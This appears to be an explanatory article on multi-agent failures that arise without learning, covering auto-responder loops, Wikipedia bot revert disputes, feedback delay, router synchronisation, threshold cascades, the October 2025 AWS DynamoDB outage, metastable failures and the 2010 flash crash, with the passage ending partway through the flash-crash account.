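# Multi-agent failures that arise without learning

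## What does it mean for machines to fail together without learning?

A multi-agent system is a set of programs or machines that act in the same environment, so that each one's actions change the conditions the others face. Examples include trading programs on one exchange, robots in one warehouse, and the maintenance scripts that edit Wikipedia. The system as a whole can fail even if every part works as its maker intended and none of them learns.

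Two automatic e-mail responders can fail together without learning anything. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday, and each leaves a program running whose only rule is to answer every incoming message with a note that the owner is away. One of them sends a last message to the other after switching the program on. The second responder answers it, the first responder answers that reply, and the exchange continues. If each reply takes a minute, the pair produces 1,440 messages a day and about 20,000 over a two-week holiday. A trial with human correspondents would not have shown the problem, because people seldom reply to an away note. Real responders usually avoid the loop with an extra rule, such as answering each sender only once.

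Network hardware can do much the same. LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a textbook chapter on surprises in protocol design, describes the Autonet, a network whose nodes formed a tree. A message for everyone travelled up to the root, which sent it back down. If someone unplugged a computer and left the cable dangling, the loose end reflected whatever reached it. The next node handled the reflection as a new message on its way up and forwarded it to the root, which sent it down again to the same loose end. This cycle repeated as fast as the network could carry the message.

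### Agents and the arrangement between them

An agent is a program or machine that observes something and chooses actions. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does, and a fixed policy stays the same during the interaction. An auto-responder, for example, observes an incoming message and sends an away note. A planner is an agent that computes its actions from a given model and goal, as a route finder does from a map and a destination. It does not update the model or the goal from experience.

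The interaction structure consists of who acts when, what each agent can see, what the agents share, and how their actions combine into outcomes. The responders take turns, each sees only its own inbox, and nothing caps the number of messages. Agents can also interact without communicating directly. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues point out in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* that one system can change the shared environment and another can sense the change later, as drivers on a busy road respond to the movement of other cars. The engineers may not know that such a channel exists.

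Two terms from game theory describe how well an agent's action fits those of the others. Suppose two backup programs share a line at night. Each needs an hour if it has the line to itself and longer if it does not. If one runs at midnight, the other's best response, the action that serves it best given what the first is doing, is to run at some other hour. Once one runs at midnight and the other at one o'clock, neither gains by moving alone, and that state is an equilibrium. Now suppose that both makers chose midnight as the default. Each program would finish sooner at one o'clock, but neither contains any step that looks for a better hour, and they will slow each other down every night until somebody edits a setting. Fixed policies can stay outside an equilibrium for ever. They can also sit in one by luck, having computed nothing. (Nor is an equilibrium always a good place to be: all the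 agents may do badly in it and need to move together to do better.)

### From the thermostat to the system that keeps training

Learning is a lasting change in an agent's policy caused by experience, so an agent that only reacts to its surroundings is not learning. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a heating controller as an example of a deterministic agent. An ordinary thermostat might turn the burner on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it as it is in between. Its behaviour changes throughout the day, but it does not learn, because its policy stays the same. At 18 degrees next January it will do what it does at 18 degrees now, whatever happens in the meantime.

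A more elaborate agent, such as a planning controller, could do the same job. It would use the weather forecast and a model of how fast the house loses heat to compute the cheapest way to reach 21 degrees by seven in the morning. It would start earlier on cold days because the forecast is one of its inputs, not because it had learned from experience. If the owner insulates the attic and nobody corrects the model, the controller will make the same error every morning.

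A manufacturer could instead train a neural network on records from thousands of houses and then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The learning then ends before the network is used. Darius and colleagues describe this separation of training from use as typical of machine learning. In the house, the frozen network is as fixed as the two thresholds, although nobody wrote down its mapping and nobody may be able to read it.

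In-context adaptation is harder to classify as learning or not learning. A language model that runs the heating might receive last week's temperature log in its input and start the burner earlier because the log shows cold mornings. Its weights have not changed, and it would lose the adjustment if someone deleted the log.

The system at the far end keeps updating its weights while in use. Darius and colleagues note that with further training, nobody can guarantee the same predictions for older data. That is a practical mark of learning in the full sense, where the same observation later leads to a different action because of what happened in between.

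Memory makes this criterion somewhat less clear. A responder that answers each sender once keeps a list of names and treats the second message from an address differently from the first. One can even describe a learning program mathematically as a fixed mapping from its entire history to its next action, and under that description no program learns. The distinction usually rests on what the designer decided beforehand. If the designer decided what each stored value does (for example, that a sender on the list gets no reply), the policy is fixed and only its inputs vary. If experience determines the response itself, the agent learns. This test works well for hand-written programs but less well for language models, whose stored text can contain both facts and instructions.

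A group of programs can also adapt without any program in it learning. Suppose the owners of a hundred trading programs replace the ten that lost most each month with copies of the ten that earned most. After a year the mix of programs is quite different, though no program has changed its policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such selection by the people who deploy and use agents among the causes of undesirable behaviour. A claim that a group failed "without learning" therefore needs a time span, since it may be true over an afternoon of trading but not over a year.

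### A test for emergent failure

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal test. Write $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ for the policies of the $N$ agents and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the joint policy, which is what they do when they run together. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a specification: true if all the behaviour in question conforms to it, false otherwise. A property is emergent when

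$$\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \;\neq\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{F}(\pi_i)$$

The large wedge means "and", taken over all the agents. The formula compares whether every policy passes on its own with whether the group passes. If the two results differ, the difference comes from the interaction. For the responders, the specification might be that no mailbox receives more than a hundred automatic notes a day. Each responder passes when it deals with an ordinary number of human correspondents, but together they deliver 720 notes a day to each mailbox and fail.

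The inequality is symmetric, so it also covers the case in which some agent fails alone but the group passes. For example, one script leaves broken links, but a second script repairs them before readers see any. Emergent failure is only the case in which every agent passes alone but the group fails.

It is a little odd to hold a single agent to a specification written for the whole group, and Altmann and colleagues separate the two. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for what the designer wants of the whole group and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N$ for the local specifications the designer gives the individual agents. The designer approximates twice, first when splitting $\mathcal{F}^*$ into local specifications and again when building a policy for each one. Errors at the second step are familiar (a program has a bug, or a network is right only most of the time). Emergent failure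 can arise from the first step alone, when all the $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ hold but $\mathcal{F}^*$ does not. Building the agents more carefully does not help in that case, as with the two responders, which both already meet "answer every message" perfectly.

The test does not depend on where the policies came from, so it applies to every grade of learning. Altmann and colleagues found the same blocked doorway with planners and with agents that had learned separately.

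Formally verifying each component does not guarantee that the whole system will work either. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes two ways in which verified components can still fail together. First, engineers may prove every property they listed but leave out one that matters, perhaps because it makes sense only for the assembled system. For example, "no collision" is a meaningful property for a car, but not for its brakes or steering alone. Second, engineers may overlook an interaction. They might prove that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. C may then disturb the exchange between A and B, for example by failing in a way that its own specification allows. P is lost even though all three components have behaved correctly. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator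 certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

### When bots undo each other's work

Odd group behaviour is not always failure, but observers can easily mistake it for failure, as a dispute about Wikipedia's bots shows. These bots are scripts that volunteers run, after approval, to fix links, check spelling or remove vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) examined the edit histories of 13 language editions, roughly from 2001 to 2010, and identified 1,549 bots. They looked for reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article, undoing another editor's later changes. They found reverts by computing a fingerprint of the full text after every edit and searching for repeats.

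On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Tsvetkova and colleagues qualified this comparison because bots edit far more than people do. Per edit, bots on English Wikipedia reverted each other much less often than humans did (0.2 per cent against 7.9 per cent). Successive reverts between bots were about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Reverts went both ways in 46 per cent of bot pairs, against 9 per cent of human pairs. The researchers concluded that well-meant programs can end up in "continuous disagreement", and they suspected that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They also thought the conflict had ended in 2013, when a central database called Wikidata took over the links between language editions, which most of the bots involved had maintained.

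Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that there had been much conflict between Wikipedia's bots. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors who had worked for the foundation behind it, which gave them inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for the site. They published their data and code. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, of which 561,936 were on articles. The median revert on an article came 62 days after the edit it undid. In about 94 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that article.

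They then read individual cases, including the bots' approval requests and the owners' discussions, and used what they found to sort the rest by the comments that bots leave with their edits. More than 60 comment patterns covered nearly all the cases. Maintaining links between languages and fixing double redirects accounted for 95.8 per cent of the article reverts.

A redirect is a page that forwards the reader from one title to another. It becomes a double redirect when somebody renames the destination page, because it then points to another redirect. In 2009 an editor changed the spacing of the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again, which restored its old text exactly. The fingerprint method counts this as one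 bot undoing another. But both bots ran the same published code, and the redirect worked after each edit, so any disagreement was between the two editors who renamed the article.

Geiger and Halfaker's most cautious estimate is that genuine conflict accounts for no more than 4 per cent of article reverts. A stricter count included only repeated reverts by the same pair on the same page, made within 180 days and not explained by routine work. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 per cent.

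Two bots in a pair can each revert the other even if most reverts go unanswered, so the finding that 46 per cent of bot pairs reverted in both directions is compatible with the finding that 94 per cent of reverts went unanswered. The two studies count different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, and two bots that tidy many thousands of pages will each undo the other somewhere. Geiger and Halfaker asked whether the answer came on the same page. Their reading is better on this point because it is much closer to what people mean by a fight. However, their percentages cover sixteen years, and on English Wikipedia the yearly number of article reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, largely after the data of Tsvetkova and colleagues end. The share of real conflict in the first decade could therefore have been higher than 4 per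 cent.

Some of the fights were real, such as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot, which kept lists of mathematical topics, wrote its links in a long form that repeated the title. FrescoBot, which cleaned up link syntax, shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They made 41 reverts before anyone noticed. Each script did what its developer had written it to do, so this is an emergent failure in the sense of Altmann and colleagues, though a very minor one.

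A more intense conflict between two bots does not qualify as machines failing together. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times within four days on one page. CyberBot II had a bug that made it delete parts of references it should have repaired. That bot's failure to meet its own specification explains the damage without a theory of groups, although AnomieBOT multiplied the damage by continuing to revert.

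In a third case, an administrator told Cydebot to move articles to a category with a longer name but forgot to update the page that RussBot consulted. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. Both scripts worked correctly. The fault lay in the interaction structure, because the two bots got the category's name from different places.

In all three cases a developer ended the conflict, and Wikipedians had already spotted and settled every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. They suggest treating a bot and its developer as one unit. That unit learns even though the bot's own policy is fixed.

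### From software faults to advanced AI

Computer scientists were collecting failures of this kind well before language models became a concern. In 2006 Jeffrey Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, called for systematic research into unwanted behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's components. He proposed two classifications, one of the kinds of misbehaviour and one of their typical causes. *11/3 Reviews* (Gomez, 2009), a set of seminar notes by Brown University students, mentions thrashing (a system spends its effort on moving work around instead of doing it) and livelock (agents keep acting but make no progress) among the kinds. The causes include massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration, unexpected load, and components that lose their good properties when combined. As one student complained, this list of causes mixes mistakes with deliberate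 design choices.

One of Mogul's examples is Ethernet capture. When two computers on a shared cable transmit at once, their messages collide, and each computer waits a random time before trying again. The range of possible waits grows with every failed attempt. The computer that gets through first goes back to short waits, so it tends to win the next collision too. A busy machine can hold the cable for long stretches while the others follow the same rule and get no access. Rushby observes that most of Mogul's examples likewise involve a loss of speed or fairness rather than an outright breakdown.

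Gomez objected that somebody with a view of the whole wrote the software, so a failure to foresee its behaviour is just a bug. Rushby takes a similar view. He suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" and attributes all such misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, the components or their interactions. The objection weakens definitions that require surprise, because what surprises one generation of engineers is in the next generation's textbooks. It matters little for Altmann and colleagues' test, which doesn't depend on surprise. The responders' loop is easy to predict and may well be called a bug, but the bug isn't in either program.

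A year before Mogul's classification, Fromm sorted emergence into four types in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, and both Altmann and colleagues and Darius and colleagues use his scheme. According to Altmann and colleagues, the types differ mainly in how much feedback the system has. They put stock market crashes in the second type, where the feedback is simple and the outcome is in principle predictable, and adaptive systems in the third. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) applies the idea to software services, describing overload that feedback loops sustain even though every component in those loops is correct.

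Hammond and colleagues extended the subject to advanced AI. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, conflict is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is undesirable cooperation, as between competitors in a market. They identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One is network effects, in which small changes in the agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the whole group. This can happen with fixed programs too. Another is destabilising dynamics, in which systems adapt to one another. They also include adaptation in their general description of multi-agent systems. They hold that the resulting risks are distinct from those of less advanced technologies. But Mogul's colliding computers never adapted their rule, so how far that claim holds depends on how many of the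 failures would still occur if the agents stopped learning.

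## How can rules that are safe alone be unsafe together?

A rule that is harmless when one machine follows it can be harmful when eleven do. Suppose several identical cooling units keep a cold store at a set temperature. They all read the same thermometer, and once a minute each unit corrects a tenth of the error shown. One unit alone brings the temperature back smoothly, but a group may not, depending on how many units there are and how old the reading is.

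### Gain and delay

If each of $N$ units corrects a fraction $g$ of the error $x(t)$ in minute $t$, and the reading is fresh, the error in the next minute is $(1 - Ng)\,x(t)$. With $g = 0.1$, ten units remove the whole error in one step. Fifteen units overshoot, but each overshoot is half the size of the last. The error shrinks towards zero with any number of units up to nineteen.

Now suppose the reading takes a minute to arrive. The units then respond to the previous error:

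$$x(t+1) = x(t) - N g\, x(t-1)$$

We can check whether this settles by looking for solutions in which the error changes by the same factor $\lambda$ every minute, which requires $\lambda^2 - \lambda + Ng = 0$. When $Ng$ is above one quarter, both solutions are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{Ng}$. The store then swings between too warm and too cold, and the swings change in size by a factor of $\sqrt{Ng}$ every minute, so they shrink if $Ng$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The one-minute delay roughly halves the number of units the store can have before the swings grow.

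If a store has just become one degree too warm, nine units swing it to 0.89 degrees too cold, then 0.78 too warm, then 0.68 too cold, and it eventually settles. Eleven units swing it to 1.2 degrees too cold, then 1.43 too warm, then 1.69 too cold, and the swings keep growing. The two extra units follow the same unchanged rule as the other nine. Older readings lower the limit further. If they are two minutes old, $Ng$ must stay below about 0.62, so the temperature settles with six units but not with seven.

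The product $Ng$ is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. Hayes, in *Everything Is Under Control*, explains that engineers have to choose a controller's gain with care. A high gain corrects errors promptly, but too high a gain magnifies them, and the danger is greatest when the loop contains delays. In the cold store nobody chooses the gain of the group. An installer can check $g$ for one unit, but $N$ is however many units people have bought. (Some loops run away without any delay, as when two pricing programs each set their price at a multiple of the other's.)

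Delay does similar damage when agents choose between resources instead of correcting an error. In 1988 Huberman and Hogg published a model of computational ecosystems, large collections of programs that compete for things like processor time. Its agents pick a resource using aged information about what the others prefer, as *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) summarises it. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* restates the model for two resources. If $f$ is the share of agents using the first one, then

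$$\frac{df}{dt} = \alpha\,\big[\rho\big(f(t-\tau)\big) - f(t)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, $\rho$ is the probability that an agent who reconsiders will prefer the first resource, and $\tau$ is the age of the information. Crowding makes a resource less attractive, so $\rho$ falls as $f$ rises. The share settles when $\tau$ is small, but a larger $\tau$ can make it oscillate, sometimes chaotically, and the system as a whole then performs worse.

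*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies independent clients that choose between servers offering the same service. If 100 clients each go to whichever of two servers had the shorter queue a minute ago, all 100 go to one server, then all 100 go to the other, and one server is always idle. This happens because each client makes the best response to out-of-date information.

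Their remedy is selective misinformation. If the servers give 30 of the 100 clients a false report, the split becomes 70 to 30 instead of 100 to 0. In terms of the cold store, the false reports lower the gain. So does turning away some requests at random, which Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam propose in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*. But the clients also respond less when they should. If one server really does slow down, 30 clients will keep going to it. *Efficiency through disinformation* treats this loss of adaptability, along with larger random fluctuations, as one side of a trade-off.

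Hogg and Huberman's own cure, in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), is a reward mechanism that increases the share of agents whose strategies work well. An almost uniform population becomes varied, and the chaos gives way to a steady state. This is adaptation at the level of the group, so adaptation can sometimes remove a failure that agents produced without it.

People can produce the same swings. *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times* presents evidence that patients in the United States consider announced waiting times when choosing an emergency department. When hospitals base the announcements on past averages, patients who are sensitive to delay can cause oscillations that lengthen the average wait, and the data suggest that this happens. More current information would reduce the swings but would not guarantee a good result,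 since even well-informed drivers, for example, can settle into an equilibrium that slows all of them.

### Falling into step

Machines can also cause trouble by doing something harmless at the same moment. Routers, the machines that pass data between networks, regularly send one another messages listing the destinations they can reach. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) showed that routers can end up sending these messages at the same time. Engineers had assumed that the messages would be spread evenly over time because every router starts its clock at a different moment. The work began in 1988 with a network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory on which each router sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending together.

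The cause in their model is that a router sets its timer for the next round only after it has prepared its own message and processed any messages that arrived in the meantime. In their simulations, preparing or processing a message takes 0.11 seconds, and the timer runs for about 121 seconds. Suppose router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's. A is still preparing its message when B's arrives, so A has to process that one too. B likewise has to prepare its own message and process A's. They both finish 0.22 seconds after A started, and they set their timers at the same instant.

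From then on the two routers tend to stay synchronized. Two messages take longer to process than one, so the pair's cycle is a little under a tenth of a second longer than a lone router's. The pair therefore drifts later relative to the other routers until its timing coincides with the next router's, which then joins it. A cluster of ten has a cycle nearly a second longer than a lone router's, so it picks up the remaining routers much faster. The routers influence each other only weakly, like the two pendulum clocks on the same wall that Huygens saw synchronize in the seventeenth century.

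Small random variations in the timers have the opposite effect, because they let a router leave a cluster. Whether the routers synchronise depends on how many there are, and the change is abrupt. Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router will in general turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. Below the threshold, even routers synchronised by a power cut will drift out of step again.

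Floyd and Jacobson recommend adding a random amount to every interval between routing messages. Routers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto needed about 0.3 seconds to process a routing message, and for them the random part would have to be at least a second. Floyd and Jacobson call this surprisingly large, although it is small compared with intervals of 30 seconds to two minutes. Designers could instead use a clock unaffected by processing time, which removes this coupling. But Floyd and Jacobson think such repairs don't solve the underlying problem, because correcting one instance of synchronisation in a deterministic protocol is likely to make another appear.

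The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of a thousand test messages from Berkeley and other sites across the internet. At least 3 per cent of those bound for Harvard or MIT were lost, and one run to MIT showed losses every 90 seconds. The cause was a group of routers that stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large routing updates, but nobody established whether those routers were synchronised. Floyd and Jacobson say they had no direct evidence that synchronised routing messages caused operational problems.

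### One threshold in a hundred

A single participant can change how a whole crowd behaves. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still gets broken, but nobody else joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters.

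The general rule is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of the crowd rioting at time $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose thresholds are $x$ or lower. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the condition for a cascade to reach all $N$ members: for every level $L$ from 0 to $N-1$, more than $L$ people must have thresholds of $L$ or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at $L = 1$. Its average threshold is 49.51, against 49.5 in the original crowd, so an observer who knew only the average would have no reason to expect a different outcome. Granovetter warned against the opposite inference too. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the people are the same.

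The same threshold arithmetic applies to machines. A program may disconnect once a certain number of others have, and a device may switch off a power line above a certain load. *Falling off the cliff*, by Coady, Cox and colleagues, describes the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in northern Ohio. Power lines sag as they carry current, and some failed after touching trees. Their load moved to other lines, which then failed too. Overload sensors elsewhere shut down more of the grid, and the blackout eventually affected 50 million people. The interaction of sound parts does not fully explain the blackout, because operators had made errors at the start and some of the sensors gave false alarms.

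Macy and Evtushenko tested how far Granovetter's result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They let members of the crowd make occasional mistakes, mostly when the number of rioters was close to their threshold, and also let people drop out again. They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, values at which Granovetter had found the outcome especially sensitive. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the groups, and the cascades failed in the rest. With an average error rate of 3 per cent, the outcome became almost entirely predictable within 25 steps, and participation rose to 100 per cent. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

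Granovetter's result may describe software better than it describes crowds, because a program that compares a count with a limit applies its threshold exactly. Unlike with routers, adding randomness would not solve the problem. In these simulations, mistakes never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded, and they started some that would have failed. If the cascade is a wave of shutdowns, a little randomness makes the outcome more predictable by making collapse more likely.

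### A race between Amazon's programs

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations happen to finish. One disabled much of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. An AWS program called the DNS Planner regularly makes plans that list the machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the directory stays up to date if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one last applied. After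 applying the plan, it deletes plans that are much older.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had made its check and was working through the list of names while the Planner issued many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest plan everywhere and began its clean-up. At about that moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one, because its check was long out of date by then. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations old, although it was now in use.

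At 11:48 p.m. the entry for DynamoDB was empty. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans. Engineers had to intervene manually and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The failure needed at least two Enactors, though AWS attributes it to a latent defect, which could fairly be called a bug in the Enactor. An Enactor working alone would have finished one plan before starting the next, so its clean-up would never have encountered an older plan in use. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability. The designers had foreseen that two might update the same entry at once, so they made each update a single transaction to ensure that the entry always held a consistent plan. This did not prevent the failure, because the old plan was itself consistent.

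### Overload that outlasts its cause

The outage continued until 2:20 the next afternoon, even though the addresses had been restored. It interrupted Prime streaming and Amazon Music and disabled the messenger Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Much of the delay came from the program that manages AWS's physical servers. It has to check in with each server every few minutes to keep its lease on that server. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases slowly ran out during the night.

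When the database came back, the manager began establishing new leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the timeouts added more work to its queue. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended.

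A backlog then built up in the program that distributes network settings, and new machines went into service before their settings arrived. Although the machines were healthy, they alternately failed and passed health checks, so the checking system kept removing them from the directory and putting them back. This extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m.

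Bronson, Charapko and colleagues had introduced the term "metastable failure" for this kind of overload in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Such a failure starts with a shock, such as a surge of traffic, but a feedback loop keeps the system in a bad state after the shock has passed. Ordinary overload ends when the extra load does, as Haeberlen (2025) points out in *Modeling Metastability*. Bronson and colleagues drew on a decade of running very large systems and found that metastable failures had caused outages lasting from minutes to hours, and could occur without any broken hardware, wrong setting or software bug. The root cause was often a feature that made the system more efficient or more reliable. AWS does not use the term, but the failure of its lease manager closely fits the description.

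The usual example is the retry storm, which *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* reproduces with two small programs, a server and a retrier. The server can handle 35 messages per step, and clients send 30 requests per step. The retrier forwards the requests and resends any that have gone four steps without an answer. If $P$ requests are overdue, the retries add $P/4$ messages per step. The server has room for only five extra messages per step, so it is overloaded once more than 20 requests are overdue. In the simulation, the system recovered from a mild surge. After a worse one, the backlog grew without limit, even though clients had gone back to sending 30 requests per step. The server took messages in order of arrival and spent more and more of its time answering retries of requests it had already answered.

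The analysis behind this example makes "sound alone" more precise by giving each component a potential, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. A component's own actions never raise its potential; only its surroundings can. The server's potential is $\max(0, Q - 35)$, where $Q$ is the number of messages in its queue, and the retrier's is $\max(0, P - 20)$. Each potential returns to zero if the surroundings behave well for long enough.

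A metastable fault is a cycle of such components in which each one has an action that can raise the next one's potential or fail to bring it down. The retrier's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server's useless answers do not shorten the retrier's list. Robots that block each other by waiting in a circle also form a cycle, but these programs keep running. The paper proves that a metastable failure requires such a cycle, but the cycle alone is not enough, because the order of events determines whether the components bring one another's potential down. If the server answers original requests before retries, or if the retrier waits longer after each failed attempt, the same two programs recover without extra capacity.

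The paper's second case, taken from the internal report on an incident at a large commercial gaming platform, did not look like overload. A manager program was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals, and when one stopped sending them, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Then several servers crashed. The load on the others rose, and some became too busy to send their signals. The manager put these to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. By the time the replacements were running, they too were too busy to send signals. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

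As in the cold store, a time lag keeps the swings going. In the proposed fix, the manager delays each sleep command by more than the waking time and the timeout combined, so that the extra servers are running before any busy one stops. The researchers proved that a redesigned manager following this rule recovers, under the simplifying assumption that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active.

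Brooker (2021) praised Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Telephone networks are an example that supports his view. Callers who cannot get through hang up and try again, which prolongs the overload. According to Coady and colleagues, telephone engineers responded by having the network switch from handling calls in order of arrival to taking the newest first during an overload, so that more callers get prompt service and fewer redial.

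It is also hard to say how common metastable failures are. The first examples were simplified versions of incidents at Facebook. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, searches public incident reports from many organisations for more examples, but companies decide which incidents to report and how much detail to give.

Methods for predicting metastable failures are still at an early stage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and imitation services to predict the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. In principle, engineers could also check components in pairs for metastable faults, and software could automate this, but the checks would cover only the interactions that somebody has thought to describe. In one data centre, the air conditioning failed and a server's processor overheated.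 A temperature manager put the server to sleep, but a load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs interacted through the server's temperature, which designers of such software rarely model.

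## How did trading programs crash a market in minutes?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points and shares had lost about a trillion dollars in market value, CNNMoney (2010) reported. There had been no news big enough to explain the fall. Programs did much of the trading in what is now called the flash crash. It is one of the best documented failures of interacting machines because the exchange where it began recorded every trade and the accounts on both sides.

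### Order books and the traders who fill them

An exchange keeps an order book for each thing it trades, listing the waiting offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks). A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will meet that price. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the best offers in the book.

Suppose the order book for a company's shares contains bids for 50 shares at 100 dollars, 50 at 99 and 20 at 90. A market order to sell 100 shares uses up the bids at 100 and 99. If another trader sells 20 shares a moment later, the price falls to 90 dollars, a tenth below where it started, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

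A market is liquid when people can trade freely at about the current price. Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, who post bids and asks at the same time and earn the small difference between them. When a seller arrives a little before a buyer, a market maker can buy from the seller and then sell to the buyer. Market makers don't want to hold much for long, because the price may move against them, so each sets a limit on its holdings. Arbitrageurs also supply liquidity, by buying something in one market and selling it in another where the price is higher. This connects sellers in one market with buyers in others.

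The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. E-minis trade only on one electronic exchange, part of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and nobody there has to keep posting bids. A fund called SPY follows the same index, but its shares trade on many stock exchanges.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

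The standard account comes from the staff of two regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures. Their report, released on 30 September 2010, is the second of three collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Worry about European government debt had made markets volatile on 6 May, and there were already fewer bids than usual.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price and no minimum duration for the sale.

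At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly). Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares against them, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then began to sell what they had just bought. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent, and SPY fell with it.

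Since few others wanted to buy, the high-frequency traders increasingly sold contracts to one another, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Despite this heavy trading, by 2:45:28 waiting bids totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

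At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

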